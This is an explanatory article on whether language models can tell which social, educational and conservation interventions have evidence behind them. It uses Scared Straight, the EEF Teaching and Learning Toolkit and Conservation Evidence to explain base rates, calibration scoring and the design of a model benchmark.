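# Can language models tell evidence-backed interventions from plausible-sounding ones?

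## What it means to know that an intervention works

Many people now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice. Some ask about social problems, such as how a school can raise attainment, how a city can cut crime or homelessness, or what a government can do about poverty. The answer usually names one or more interventions, which are programmes, policies or practices intended to change an outcome. Researchers have run thousands of careful tests of such interventions. Many that sounded sensible had little effect, and a few did harm. A good adviser therefore needs to know which interventions have evidence behind them, how strong that evidence is, and which have not been tested. We cannot assume that a language model knows this, because it can write as fluently about a failed programme as about a proven one.

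### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison began giving aggressive talks to visiting teenagers who were delinquent or thought to be at risk. The talks, which often included exaggerated stories of rape and murder, were meant to deter the teenagers from crime by showing them what prison was like. The makers of a 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 participants had stayed out of trouble for three months, and more than 30 jurisdictions soon copied the programme. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, find its popularity unsurprising because it fitted a common belief in getting tough, cost very little (under a dollar per participant in one Maryland version), and gave prisoners a way to do some good.

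The film had no comparison group. The criminologist James Finckenauer supplied one by randomly assigning 82 young people to attend the programme or not, then following them through court records for six months. He found that 41 per cent of those who attended committed new offences, compared with 11 per cent of those who did not. Petrosino and colleagues gathered nine trials of such programmes, with 946 young people in eight US states, for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. They could pool reoffending figures from seven of the trials, which gave a combined odds ratio of 1.72, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.13 to 2.62. An odds ratio above 1 here means that those who attended reoffended more. If 30 per cent of a group would have reoffended without the programme, a ratio of 1.72 means that about 42 per cent would reoffend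 after attending it.

The failure to prevent crime is well established, and the harm is likely but less secure. Finckenauer's trial, which had the worst results of the seven, also had the worst problem with randomization: only eight of the eleven agencies that referred young people assigned them correctly. Without that trial, the odds ratio falls to 1.47 and the interval only just excludes no effect. *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021) covered a broader set of 13 American studies, adding some non-randomized ones, later follow-ups and young people's own reports of offending. It found an average effect on delinquency of almost exactly zero. All of this evidence is old, since neither review found an eligible study published after 1992.

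The same studies help to explain why the idea survives. Van der Put and colleagues found that the programmes did improve teenagers' attitudes towards crime. In a California trial, participants did better than the control group on every attitude measure, yet 81 per cent of them were arrested within a year, against 67 per cent of the control group. In Illinois, participants, parents and teachers unanimously supported the visits, though the police figures tended to be worse for participants. Supporters saw a change in what teenagers said, but it did not carry over into the teenagers' behaviour. Sincere testimonials like these accumulate even for programmes that fail, and some presumably end up in the text that language models learn from.

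The question is still current. In July 2026 Costa Rica's president, Laura Fernández, proposed taking at-risk students to a new high-security prison as a deterrent (Montero Salazar, 2026, *¿La cárcel como lección?*). A technical team at the education ministry warned that visits could have the opposite effect (Murillo, 2026, *Visitas a cárceles aumentan la delincuencia juvenil, advierte MEP*). By September the education minister had distanced himself from the plan (Villegas, 2026, *Ministro rechaza idea de presidenta de llevar estudiantes a cárceles*).

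### What a trial can settle

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which people, schools or towns receive an intervention. This makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, such as motivation or family trouble. If the groups later differ by more than luck would produce, the intervention caused the difference. We can't conclude from the documentary's 94 per cent that the prison visits worked, because most of those 17 teenagers might have stayed out of trouble for three months without them.

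Trials measure different outcomes in different units, so researchers often divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, a measure of how widely individual results spread. The result is called the effect size. Suppose scores on a test have an SD of 15 points, and tutored pupils average 103 while untutored pupils average 100. The effect size is 3/15, or 0.2 SD. For comparison, a year of schooling and growing older raises standardized reading scores by only about 0.23 SD between the fifth and sixth grades, according to *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019).

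The size of an effect is separate from how far the evidence for it can be trusted. A tiny, badly run study can produce a huge effect. Public databases therefore also grade the evidence. *What Works in Social Policy?*, for instance, reserves its top tier for sizable effects found in two or more trials, or in one large trial across several sites.

An intervention can lack a proven benefit for different reasons. Prison visits were tested and failed. For talks by former prisoners in schools, a variant popular in the Netherlands, van der Put and colleagues searched for evaluations and found none. The evidence can also be mixed, as it is for the Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit low-income first-time mothers. Jon Baron, then head of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, told Congress that three well-conducted trials had shown major benefits, including 20 to 50 per cent less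 child abuse, neglect and injury (Baron (2013), in *Statement of Jon Baron*). Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* includes a later evaluation of the programme's expansion in South Carolina among its examples of exemplary programmes that had zero or negligible effects.

A trial can also be inconclusive. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis computed a Bayes factor for each of 141 large education trials, which is how many times more likely the data are if the intervention works than if it does nothing. They took a factor above 3 as support for an effect and one below 1/3 as support for no effect. By that standard, 23 per cent of the trials supported an effect, 38 per cent supported no effect, and 40 per cent were inconclusive (the figures are rounded). "Studies found no significant effect" can describe either of the last two groups, but a programme that has convincingly failed is a candidate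 for closure, while an untested or unresolved one may warrant a better trial.

### How often promising programmes work

Those 141 trials also give one of the cleanest estimates of a base rate, the share of comparable interventions that worked in rigorous tests. They involved 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation in the UK and the National Center for Education Evaluation and Regional Assistance in the US commissioned the trials, and both publish every result, including failures. Both aimed to test interventions they considered promising. The average effect was 0.06 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.08), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Effects were significantly positive in 23 per cent of the trials and significantly negative in 3 per cent.

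The wider education literature reports much larger effects. John Hattie's synthesis of more than 800 meta-analyses found an average of 0.40 SD. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis attribute part of the gap to unpublished failures, selective analysis, and tests that researchers wrote to match their own programmes. A language model learns about education roughly by reading everything in print, so it could come to expect effects several times too large.

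The 23 per cent figure calls for caution because some of the interventions without a significant result probably do help a little. The average trial had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.06 SD (the match between the two figures is a coincidence).

In other counts too, most of the interventions tested had little or no benefit. Baron and Sawhill (2010), in *Federal Programs for Youth*, looked at the ten cases since 1990 in which evaluators had tested an entire US federal social programme by random assignment. Nine showed weak or no positive effects, including the $1.5 billion Job Corps and the $7 billion Head Start preschool programme. The exception, Early Head Start, had modest benefits. In his testimony, Baron said that about 90 per cent of 90 education interventions and about 75 per cent of 13 employment and training interventions had weak or no positive effects.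 In business, 80 to 90 per cent of 13,000 trials of new products and strategies at Google and Microsoft reportedly found no significant effect.

All these shares depend on what counts as working. The economist Eva Vivalt, founder of the research group AidGrade, made some quick calculations on international development trials for *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*, an article by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. She found that 60 to 70 per cent of individual trial results were not significant. When she pooled the trials by type of intervention, 70 to 80 per cent of types showed at least one significant benefit. But when she kept only outcomes that at least three papers had studied, 60 to 70 per cent of the pooled results were again not significant. For a named education or training programme, judged on the outcome it exists to improve, a chance of success between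 one in ten and one in four seems a fair starting point. Vivalt also guessed that only 1 or 2 per cent of programmes ever get a randomized trial, so most programmes an adviser could suggest have no trial result of their own.

A field can do good on average even if most projects in it fail. An adviser who said "most things fail" about every proposal would therefore usually be right, but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with simple arithmetic. If three trials find no effect, no effect and a benefit of three units, the average benefit is one unit, although two of the three projects failed. Work with young offenders looks like such a field. *The 40-year debate* (Pappas and Dent, 2021) combined 48 meta-analyses and systematic reviews and found that programmes for juvenile offenders are associated with less reoffending on average. The correlation was -0.09,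 or roughly nine fewer reoffenders per hundred where about half would otherwise be expected to reoffend. Baron and Sawhill also point to individual successes, such as Career Academies in low-income high schools, which raised later earnings by an average of $2,200 a year.

### Four abilities that can come apart

Knowing what works is at least four abilities, and the prison visits can illustrate each of them.

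- Recalling graded evidence: asked how reviewers rate prison visits, the model answers that they do not reduce offending and may increase it.
- Forecasting an untested effect: asked what a trial of former prisoners' talks in schools would find, the model gives a sensible estimate although there is no result to remember.
- Stating evidence strength: asked how sure anyone can be that prison visits do harm, the model explains that seven pooled trials point to harm, that a broader analysis points to no effect, and that the studies are old and American.
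- Giving open-ended advice: asked by an official how to keep students away from gangs, the model suggests approaches with a better record, and does not slip prison visits into the list because they sound reasonable.

Recalling whether an intervention worked depends partly on having seen the result in training, and a model is likely to have seen a famous failure like Scared Straight. A model could know a hundred such results and still be unable to predict how a new programme will turn out. Forecasts can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with knowing particular studies. Someone who predicted an effect of 0.06 SD for every large education trial would rarely be far off, but those predictions wouldn't help anyone choose between two programmes.

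Strength is harder to get right than direction, partly because careful people disagree about it. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Prison awareness programmes*, a page in a British toolkit on youth violence, says that such programmes could increase crime and gives the estimate a high confidence rating. Van der Put and colleagues argue for a more nuanced view. A model that correctly repeats the toolkit's verdict may therefore still overstate the case for harm.

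Open-ended questions are harder than exam questions, which name the intervention and signal that the answer should rest on evidence. The Costa Rican official's question does neither, so the model has to recall the relevant findings unprompted and give them more weight than what sounds sensible. Even good advice doesn't show that the model recalled the evidence. Tutoring sounds helpful and has good evidence behind it, so a model that relied on plausibility alone would recommend it too. The informative cases are those where plausibility and evidence favor different answers.

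### Scoring stated confidence

Two of these abilities, forecasting and stating strength, involve degrees of confidence, and researchers need a way to mark them. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and results. If a model attaches 70 per cent confidence to each of ten claims and seven prove true, it is well calibrated on those claims. If only four do, it is overconfident. (Ten claims are too few for a real test.)

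The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a programme an 80 per cent chance of working scores 0.04 if it works and 0.64 if it fails. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, one who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying 90 per cent. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

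The score reflects both how well a forecaster knows the base rate and how well they can tell which programmes work. If 23 of 100 trials find a benefit, a forecaster who finds every programme plausible and says 80 per cent each time scores 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 per cent. A second forecaster who always says 23 per cent scores 0.18 and is perfectly calibrated, but hasn't distinguished good programmes from bad ones. A third gives 30 of the trials a 60 per cent chance each, and 18 of those succeed. They give the other 70 a 7 per cent chance each, and 5 succeed. This forecaster is also calibrated, and scores 0.12. The improvement from 0.18 to 0.12 comes entirely from knowing something about the individual programmes.

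## The Teaching and Learning Toolkit: a graded database as an answer key

To compute a Brier score, a tester needs the right answers. For questions about social programmes, these can come from an evidence-graded database, a public collection that rates many interventions for effect and strength of evidence. One example is the Teaching and Learning Toolkit, which advises English schools on raising attainment. Researchers at Durham University wrote the first version in 2011 for a charity, the Sutton Trust, to help schools spend new government money for disadvantaged pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned many of the large trials behind the 23 per cent base rate, adopted it the same year. According to the foundation's *EEF launches comprehensive updates to ten strands* (2025), 69 per cent of headteachers and school leaders use the Toolkit to inform their decisions.

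The Toolkit rates broad approaches, such as homework or one-to-one tuition, rather than named programmes. For each approach, or "strand", the foundation publishes an average effect on attainment and ratings for cost and strength of evidence.

### From studies to months of progress

Work on a strand begins with deciding which studies to include, and *Education Endowment Foundation Evidence Database* (Higgins, Villanueva Aguilera and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules. Most of the pupils must be aged 3 to 18, and the approach must run in an ordinary educational setting for at least a week or five hours. The study must compare pupils who received the approach with pupils who did not, and must measure attainment in a way that allows an effect size to be calculated. The rules exclude laboratory experiments and studies that measure only attitudes. A study need not be randomized, so a comparison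 of similar classes can qualify. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Teaching and Learning Toolkit* explainer, the foundation added rules in 2025 that studies must date from 1990 or later and include at least 30 pupils.

Many studies report several results, so trained coders choose one from each, preferably a standardized test of reading or mathematics. This choice can change the measured effect. For example, a class that has practised letter sounds will probably do well on a test of recognizing letters, but that score would overstate how much their reading has improved.

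Higgins, Katsipataki and colleagues (2022), in *The Teaching and Learning Toolkit*, describe the calculation that follows. They work out an effect size for each study, with a small correction for small samples, and then average the effect sizes within the strand, giving more weight to precise studies. In this kind of average, each study's weight is

1 / (SE² + τ²)

where SE is the study's standard error (how far chance is likely to have moved its result) and τ² is the variance in true effects from one study to another. The second term matters a good deal. Take a big study with a standard error of 0.05 and a small one with 0.20. If the true effect were the same everywhere, τ² would be zero and the big study would count 16 times as much as the small one. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 across studies, so that τ² is 0.09, the big study counts only 1.4 times as much. Small studies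 therefore carry a lot of weight wherever results vary widely, and small education studies tend to report larger effects.

The last step turns the average into months of additional progress. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2023) converts an effect of 0.05 to 0.09 SD into one month, 0.10 to 0.18 into two, 0.19 to 0.26 into three, and so on up to twelve months at about 1 SD. Teachers like the unit, but it is rough. The table treats a year's progress as about 1 SD at every age, whereas Lortie-Forgues and Inglis put the normal gain in reading between the fifth and sixth grades at only 0.23 SD, which the table would convert into three months. Higgins and colleagues concede that the conversion is problematic, partly because progress varies with age. A model that has learned the research well may therefore still give the wrong number of months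 because it hasn't learned the conversion table.

### Cost and padlocks

The cost rating covers only extra spending, so it leaves out the cost of teachers the school already employs. The bands are very low (less than £80 per pupil per year), low (up to £200), moderate (up to £720), high (up to £1,200) and very high. Approaches with the same estimated effect can differ in cost. The guide puts both one-to-one tuition and peer tutoring at five extra months of progress, but tuition is considerably more expensive.

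The foundation shows strength of evidence as zero to five padlocks. The starting number depends on how many studies met the entry rules:

| Eligible studies | Starting padlocks | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 11 | 0 | Insufficient, so no months figure |
| 11 to 39 | 1 | Very limited |
| 40 to 59 | 2 | Limited |
| 60 to 79 | 3 | Moderate |
| 80 to 119 | 4 | Extensive |
| 120 or more | 5 | Very extensive |

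A strand can then lose padlocks for five reasons:

- Only a small share of the studies are recent.
- A large share are not randomized trials.
- A large share took place in conditions unlike normal school practice, for example with researchers doing the teaching.
- A large share had no independent evaluator. Organizations that evaluate their own approach typically report larger effects.
- The results vary a lot, and the analysts cannot explain why.

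Because the number of studies sets the starting rating, padlocks partly measure how much researchers have studied a subject. Ten excellent trials of a new approach would receive no padlocks, while 120 mediocre studies would start with five and might end up with two or three.

### Four ratings

The following ratings cover the main combinations of effect and evidence.

| Approach | Eligible studies | Extra months | Strength of evidence | Last reviewed |
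|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and self-regulation | 355 | +8 | Extensive | May 2025 |
| Homework | 43 | +5 | Very limited | August 2021 |
| Setting and streaming | 58 | 0 | Very limited | July 2021 |
| School uniform | 8 | No figure | Insufficient | October 2025 |

Metacognition here means teaching pupils to plan, monitor and evaluate their own learning. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Metacognition and self-regulation* page says the approach lost one padlock because many of the studies were not independently evaluated. The effect is large and the evidence is plentiful, but the page also warns that schools can find the benefit hard to achieve.

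Homework has a respectable average effect of five months' progress but much weaker support. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Homework* page says it lost padlocks for evidence strength because many studies were not randomized and many were not independently evaluated. The foundation also gives one-to-one tuition five months, but that estimate drew on 123 studies in 2022, almost three times as many as the homework estimate. An adviser who knew only the months would treat the two as equally reliable choices.

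Setting and streaming means teaching pupils in separate classes according to their current attainment, for one subject or for most of them. In the studies behind the Education Endowment Foundation's *Setting and streaming* page, these pupils made about the same progress as pupils in mixed classes, even though the practice sounds efficient because each teacher has a narrower range of pupils. The foundation's *School uniform* page gives no estimate, because eight studies are too few and schools often change their uniform policy at the same time as other things.

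### What other clearinghouses count

Organizations that run such databases, often called clearinghouses, differ in what they grade. The What Works Clearinghouse, part of the US Department of Education, grades individual studies. Its *Study Review Protocol* (2024) covers, among others, studies cited as evidence in the department's grant competitions. A randomized trial that loses few participants can earn the top rating, while a comparison of well-matched groups can earn only a lower passing rating. Social Programs That Work, another American site, grades named programmes and relies on randomized trials. A programme can reach its top tier with a single trial if that trial is large and spans several sites. The Youth Endowment Fund's toolkit on youth violence is closer to the Teaching and Learning Toolkit, with separate ratings for effect and confidence.

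Because of these differences, the same evidence can be rated very differently. Suppose a new kind of school programme raised attainment by 0.25 SD in its only trial, which was large, randomized, multi-site and independently evaluated. The trial could earn the What Works Clearinghouse's top rating for a study, and the programme would be a candidate for the top tier of Social Programs That Work. If the programme didn't fit an existing Toolkit strand, it would get no padlocks and no months figure, because it would have fewer than eleven studies. If it did fit one, its result would be averaged with the results of the strand's other studies. Higgins remarks in Tes' *Toolkit puts ‘best bets’ at teachers’ fingertips* that once a strand has about 100 studies, one or two more are unlikely to change much. Homework, by contrast, gets a months figure in the Toolkit from forty-three mostly non-randomized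 studies, most of which could not count towards a tier that requires randomized trials.

For someone writing an exam, the Toolkit has an advantage over a list of proven programmes because it also reports approaches with no effect or a negative one. A list of successes would omit both prison visits, which failed, and former prisoners' talks in schools, which seem to be untested.

### Turning ratings into questions

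"Does homework work?" is too vague to mark as right or wrong. A tester has to specify the outcome, the threshold and the date of the rating, as in "In the Toolkit as published in 2022, did homework add five or more months of progress on average?" The tester could also ask, without mentioning the Toolkit, whether controlled studies in schools show an average gain of at least 0.36 SD, where the five-month band begins. The second wording is closer to what a teacher needs to know, but a model could more easily disagree with the answer key for a good reason, such as relying on a different review.

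Whether the exam tests anything depends on the threshold. The table in Higgins and colleagues gives figures for 26 strands, and 24 of them are above zero. If the question were simply whether each approach helps, a model that was certain every approach did would score 0.08, which looks excellent. The same habit would be disastrous when forecasting the large commissioned trials. A threshold of five months divides the strands more evenly, with 10 of the 26 (38 per cent) reaching it.

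This worked example uses eight strands. The months come from the 2022 table. The probabilities are invented and represent a model's answers when asked whether each approach adds five months or more.

| Approach | Extra months | Five or more? | Model's probability | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and self-regulation | +7 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| One-to-one tuition | +5 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.01 |
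| Homework | +5 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Summer schools | +3 | No | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Reducing class size | +2 | No | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Mentoring | +2 | No | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Setting and streaming | 0 | No | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Repeating a year | -5 | No | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.36, and dividing by eight gives a Brier score of 0.17. A forecaster who knew only the base rate and answered 0.38 every time would score 0.23, so the model's answers reflect some information about the individual approaches. A forecaster who found every approach plausible and answered 0.80 every time would score 0.42.

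More than a third of the model's penalty comes from class size, where the popular answer differs from the evidence. If its answer there had been 0.30 instead of 0.70, its score would have been 0.12. Because one answer can change the score this much, eight questions are too few to rank models. Even the full Toolkit has only about 30 strands. This is one reason to build longer exams from larger databases such as Conservation Evidence, which covers wildlife protection.

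### Scoring ordered grades

A yes-or-no question throws away information. It treats class size, at two months, and repeating a year, at minus five, as the same answer. The foundation's own descriptions allow a finer scale of four grades: no benefit (zero or below), low (one or two months), moderate (three to five) and high (six or more). The model then spreads its probability over all four. A plain Brier score on these grades would ignore their order, so that a guess of "high" for a low-impact approach would cost no more than a guess of "moderate". The ranked probability score takes the order into account:

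RPS = [(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (Fₖ₋₁ − Oₖ₋₁)²] / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of grades. F₁ is the probability the model gives to the lowest grade, F₂ its probability for the lowest two together, and so on. Each O is 1 if the true grade is among those counted in the matching F, and 0 otherwise. Like the Brier score, this score is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better. With only two grades, the formula reduces to the squared gap used above.

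In the class size example, the true grade is low. Suppose a model gives 5 per cent to no benefit, 15 per cent to low, 60 per cent to moderate and 20 per cent to high. The running totals F are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.80, and the values of O are 0, 1 and 1. The squared gaps are 0.0025, 0.64 and 0.04, so the score is 0.6825 / 3, or 0.23. If the model instead gives 20 per cent to moderate and 60 per cent to high, the score worsens to 0.33, although the probability on the correct grade is still 15 per cent. A forecaster who used only the share of strands in each grade (2, 5, 15 and 4 of the 26) would score 0.19, better than either of the model's forecasts.

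The same formula works for the padlock ratings of evidence strength, which have six grades from zero to five. Effect and evidence strength need separate scores because a single overall mark would hide the most useful error to catch, where a model correctly rates the effect of homework as moderate but wrongly rates the evidence as excellent.

"Insufficient evidence" doesn't describe the size of an effect, so it can't be ranked below "no benefit" or halfway between harm and help. The cleanest solution is to ask first whether there are enough good studies to estimate an effect, and to ask about its size only where there are.

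### Averages that hide variation

Even a correctly copied rating may be a poor answer to a particular school's question. The zero for setting and streaming combines a small loss for low-attaining pupils with a small gain for high-attaining ones. A model that warns a headteacher about the effect on weaker pupils gives better advice than one that reports no effect, but its answer would be marked wrong under a simple key. Results also vary by place. Teaching at the Right Level, which overlaps somewhat with setting and has become popular in developing countries, tends to show better results than the average for the setting and streaming strand. The foundation suggests this may be because pupils there start with a wider range of attainment and because the approach includes other elements.

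Higgins and colleagues measured this variation with a statistic called I², the share of the differences between study results that reflects real differences in effect and not chance. I² ranged from 72 to 99 per cent across the strands. They could explain much of the variation for teaching assistants but little for metacognition, where I² fell only from 99 to 93 per cent after they allowed for study features such as sample size, type of test and school subject. They also note that effects vary more within strands than between them. So knowing that a school plans to use "feedback" or "mentoring" helps less in predicting the likely result than the difference between two strands' ratings might suggest.

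One Toolkit label can cover very different activities. In *Changing how we think about ‘what works’*, the Education Endowment Foundation describes programmes as packages of teaching strategies, resources, training and support. Evaluators test these together, so a good result does not show which parts helped. The foundation has begun to break programmes down into 78 components to compare them. It also warns in its *EEF Toolkit summary* that the Toolkit cannot predict how an approach will be received in a particular school. A model can therefore score perfectly against the answer key and still predict the next trial poorly.

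### Ratings that move

In 2021 the Durham team stopped averaging the results of existing reviews, some of which overlapped or used different rules for including studies, and went back to the individual studies. Of the 24 strands with comparable figures before and after, 11 rose by at least a month and 4 fell by at least a month. Only three moved by more than one month: feedback fell from eight months to six, mentoring rose from zero to two, and teaching assistants rose from one to four. The team found the general similarity reassuring, and it is for the broad ranking, but the correct answer to the yes-or-no question "Does mentoring raise attainment?" changed from no to yes.

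In May 2025, the foundation revised ten strands, adding new studies and applying the stricter rules on age and sample size. It added 107 studies to the metacognition strand, and the estimate rose from seven months to eight. It planned to revise the remaining strands in late 2025 and early 2026, and then to update every strand once a year. An exam therefore needs a dated copy of the ratings, and a model should not lose marks for missing a change made after its knowledge cutoff.

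Old and new versions also circulate together. In June 2026 another copy of the foundation's metacognition page still showed seven months with the label "very high impact", while the revised page has eight months and the label "high impact". This mismatch probably arises because the labels differ between editions. The foundation's guide calls six to eight months "high", while Evidence for Learning's *Using the Toolkits*, which covers the Australian edition, calls anything from six months up "very high". The padlock rule varies too. The foundation's guide requires 120 studies for five padlocks, but Research Schools Network's *Making the most of the EEF Teaching and Learning Toolkit* requires 90. Effect sizes are safer to use than any of these labels.

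### Blanks that turn into zeros

The most serious error a tester could make is to record missing evidence as evidence of failure, and some published pages make this error easy. Learning styles is the theory that pupils learn better when lessons match a personal style, such as listening or looking. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Learning styles* page gives no figure because the researchers found no study that met the entry rules. The Queen Rania Foundation in Jordan publishes a regional edition of the Toolkit, and its *Learning styles* page shows an impact of 0 and an effect of 0.00 beside the words "insufficient evidence". Its *School uniform* page shows the same zeros. Anyone who collected the numbers automatically would group both approaches with setting and streaming, whose zero is based on 58 studies.

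The learning styles entry also shows how hard it can be to mark a good answer. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teaching & Learning Toolkit* (2018) rated the approach as low impact based on limited evidence, and the method used at the time gave it two extra months of progress. A model that repeats this is out of date, but one that says school trials have shown learning styles to fail is also wrong according to the current Toolkit. The page does give reasons for doubt: there is very little evidence that stable learning styles exist, and restricting pupils to one kind of activity may hold them back. The best answer is that rigorous school studies are lacking and the theory looks weak, which doesn't fit a marking scheme with only "works" and "doesn't work".

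### How weak can the evidence behind a label be?

Critics have objected for years that the Toolkit makes poor evidence look scientific. Academics called the Toolkit "extremely misleading and utterly unhelpful" in the Tes article *EEF toolkit ‘more akin to pig farming than science’* (2017). Rachel France (2026), in *The Education Endowment Foundation Toolkit*, examined the strand on behaviour interventions and found that most of its studies had little relevance to British classrooms today. The studies also covered such different programmes and pupils that France considers it problematic to summarise them with a single figure in months. France suggests the result may be a kind of "science-washing".

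The large commissioned trials give the critics some support. The 26 strands with a figure in 2022 have an average effect of 0.28 SD, while the trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis analysed averaged 0.06 SD. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since a trial tests one programme, often against schools that already use decent methods, while a strand covers work from many countries and decades. Small projects may also achieve more because their developers can supervise them closely. But these differences are unlikely to explain all of a nearly fivefold gap. Some of it probably comes from small, non-randomized and self-evaluated studies. The foundation deducts padlocks for such studies, which lowers a strand's evidence rating but leaves its number of months unchanged.

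The Education Endowment Foundation has answered several of these criticisms, most directly in *Our Teaching and Learning Toolkit*, a post written before the 2021 change of method. There the foundation argues that pooling many studies gives a more robust estimate than relying on one, that the padlocks take account of disagreement between results, and that it publishes independent trials of promising approaches, whatever they find. In its guide, it adds that fixed entry rules prevent anyone from picking only favourable studies. Higgins and colleagues claim only that the Toolkit identifies "best bets". They also found that sample size typically explained only about 3 per cent of the variation within a strand. This is evidence that small studies don't account for most of the differences, but it doesn't show what the averages would be if every study were large and independent.

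The defence justifies only some uses of the Toolkit. Schools have to choose something, and a transparent summary with warnings is better than a sales brochure or a single famous study. The Toolkit is also a reliable answer key for large contrasts, such as metacognition against repeating a year. But a one-month difference between two strands is too small to mark a model on, and the headline figures for months of progress are a poor guide to what a rigorous trial of a new programme would find.

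### Pages a model may have memorized

These ratings probably appear many times in language models' training data. The Toolkit is free online and has editions in several languages. English schools must also publish how they spend their funding for disadvantaged pupils, and many use the Toolkit to justify their choices. A model may therefore answer correctly just by recalling the phrase "high impact for very low cost". That is legitimate if the test is meant to measure recall of graded evidence, but it doesn't show that the model could judge an unfamiliar set of studies.

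The Toolkit's revisions can help show whether a model is repeating an old figure. A model that puts feedback at eight months is probably repeating a version from before 2021, and one that puts metacognition at seven is likely repeating one from before May 2025. To test judgement, a tester could describe the evidence for homework without naming the approach: 43 studies, most of them not randomized and most without an independent evaluator. A model that understands evidence should be wary of the average effect. Testers could also ask models to predict each new figure before the annual update is published, though a forecast of "no change" would be hard to beat for large strands, since a few extra studies seldom change their figures.

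## Conservation Evidence: an exam drawn from a graded database

Conservation Evidence is a free database of studies on actions meant to protect wildlife, such as closing roads while amphibians migrate. It is run from the University of Cambridge and is far larger than the Toolkit. According to the university's *Conservation Evidence* page, the project had assessed almost 4,000 actions by 2026.

Conservation also has interventions that sound plausible but fail. Britain has spent at least £1 million on bat gantries, large structures over main roads that are supposed to help bats avoid traffic. Grimwood and Christie point out in *AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions* that road builders used them for many years, although the evidence suggests they are largely ineffective.

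### How the database grades an action

For each action, the team summarizes every study it has found and writes a few key messages. A study qualifies if somebody carried out the action and measured what happened, so one without a comparison group can get in. A panel of experts reads the summaries, and each member anonymously gives three scores from 0 to 100 per cent, which Sutherland (2021), in *What Works in Conservation*, defines:

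- Effectiveness reflects the direction and size of the reported effects.
- Certainty reflects the number, quality and coverage of the studies.
- Harms reflects side effects on the species or habitat that the action is meant to help.

Panel members can revise their scores after seeing a summary of everyone's scores and comments. The median scores then determine the category, using thresholds from Conservation Evidence's *What Works in Conservation* page:

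| Category | Effectiveness | Certainty | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Over 60% | Over 60% | Under 20% |
| Likely to be beneficial | Over 60% | 40–60% | Under 20% |
| | or 40–60% | 40% or more | Under 20% |
| Trade-off between benefit and harms | 40% or more | 40% or more | 20% or more |
| Unknown effectiveness | Any | Under 40% | Any |
| Unlikely to be beneficial | Under 40% | 40–60% | Under 20% |
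| Likely to be ineffective or harmful | Under 40% | Over 60% | Any |
| | or under 40% | 40% or more | 20% or more |

Some of the results would be hard to guess. The chapter *Amphibian conservation*, by Smith, Meredith and Sutherland, lists managing ditches as likely to be beneficial, but fencing livestock and wild hogs out of ponds as likely to be ineffective or harmful.

These rules treat weak evidence more strictly than the Toolkit does. An action could score 80 per cent for effectiveness on the basis of one badly designed study, but if the panel puts certainty at 25 per cent, the published category is "unknown effectiveness". The Toolkit still credits homework with five months' progress and uses the padlocks to show the doubt. But because Conservation Evidence combines effect and certainty in one category, "likely to be beneficial" can mean a large effect with middling evidence or a middling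 effect with excellent evidence, so a tester who wants to mark effect and strength of evidence separately needs the panel's original scores.

### Ten models sit the exam

In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) turned the database into a multiple-choice exam. Of the 3,890 actions it listed at the time, they used only the 2,250 that had at least one study. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used each action's key messages to write three or four questions, each with four possible answers. Automatic filters then removed questions whose wording gave the answer away, questions with several versions of the right answer, and questions that asked only for an action's effectiveness rating, which left 1,867.

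The team gave the questions to ten models in six conditions. In the closed-book condition, a model saw only the question. In two others, it also received the database page the question was drawn from, either alone or with a random page on the same group of species or habitat. In the remaining three, a search program picked two pages and added them to the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

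Keyword search ranks pages by the words they share with the question, so it can miss a page that makes the same point in other words. Meaning-based search uses a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts about similar things, and then finds the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Hybrid search takes the top five pages from each of these methods, and another small model compares them with the question and keeps the best two.

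OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest in all six conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored lowest. The table gives the percentage of the 1,867 questions that each model answered correctly.

| Condition | Right page supplied or found | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of ten models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | – | 62.6 | 65.6 | 69.8 |
| Right page | 100 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 95.3 |
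| Right page and a random one | 100 | 86.1 | 91.4 | 94.4 |
| Keyword search | 61.8 | 73.9 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| Meaning-based search | 75.2 | 77.8 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
| Hybrid search | 83.2 | 80.1 | 85.9 | 90.2 |

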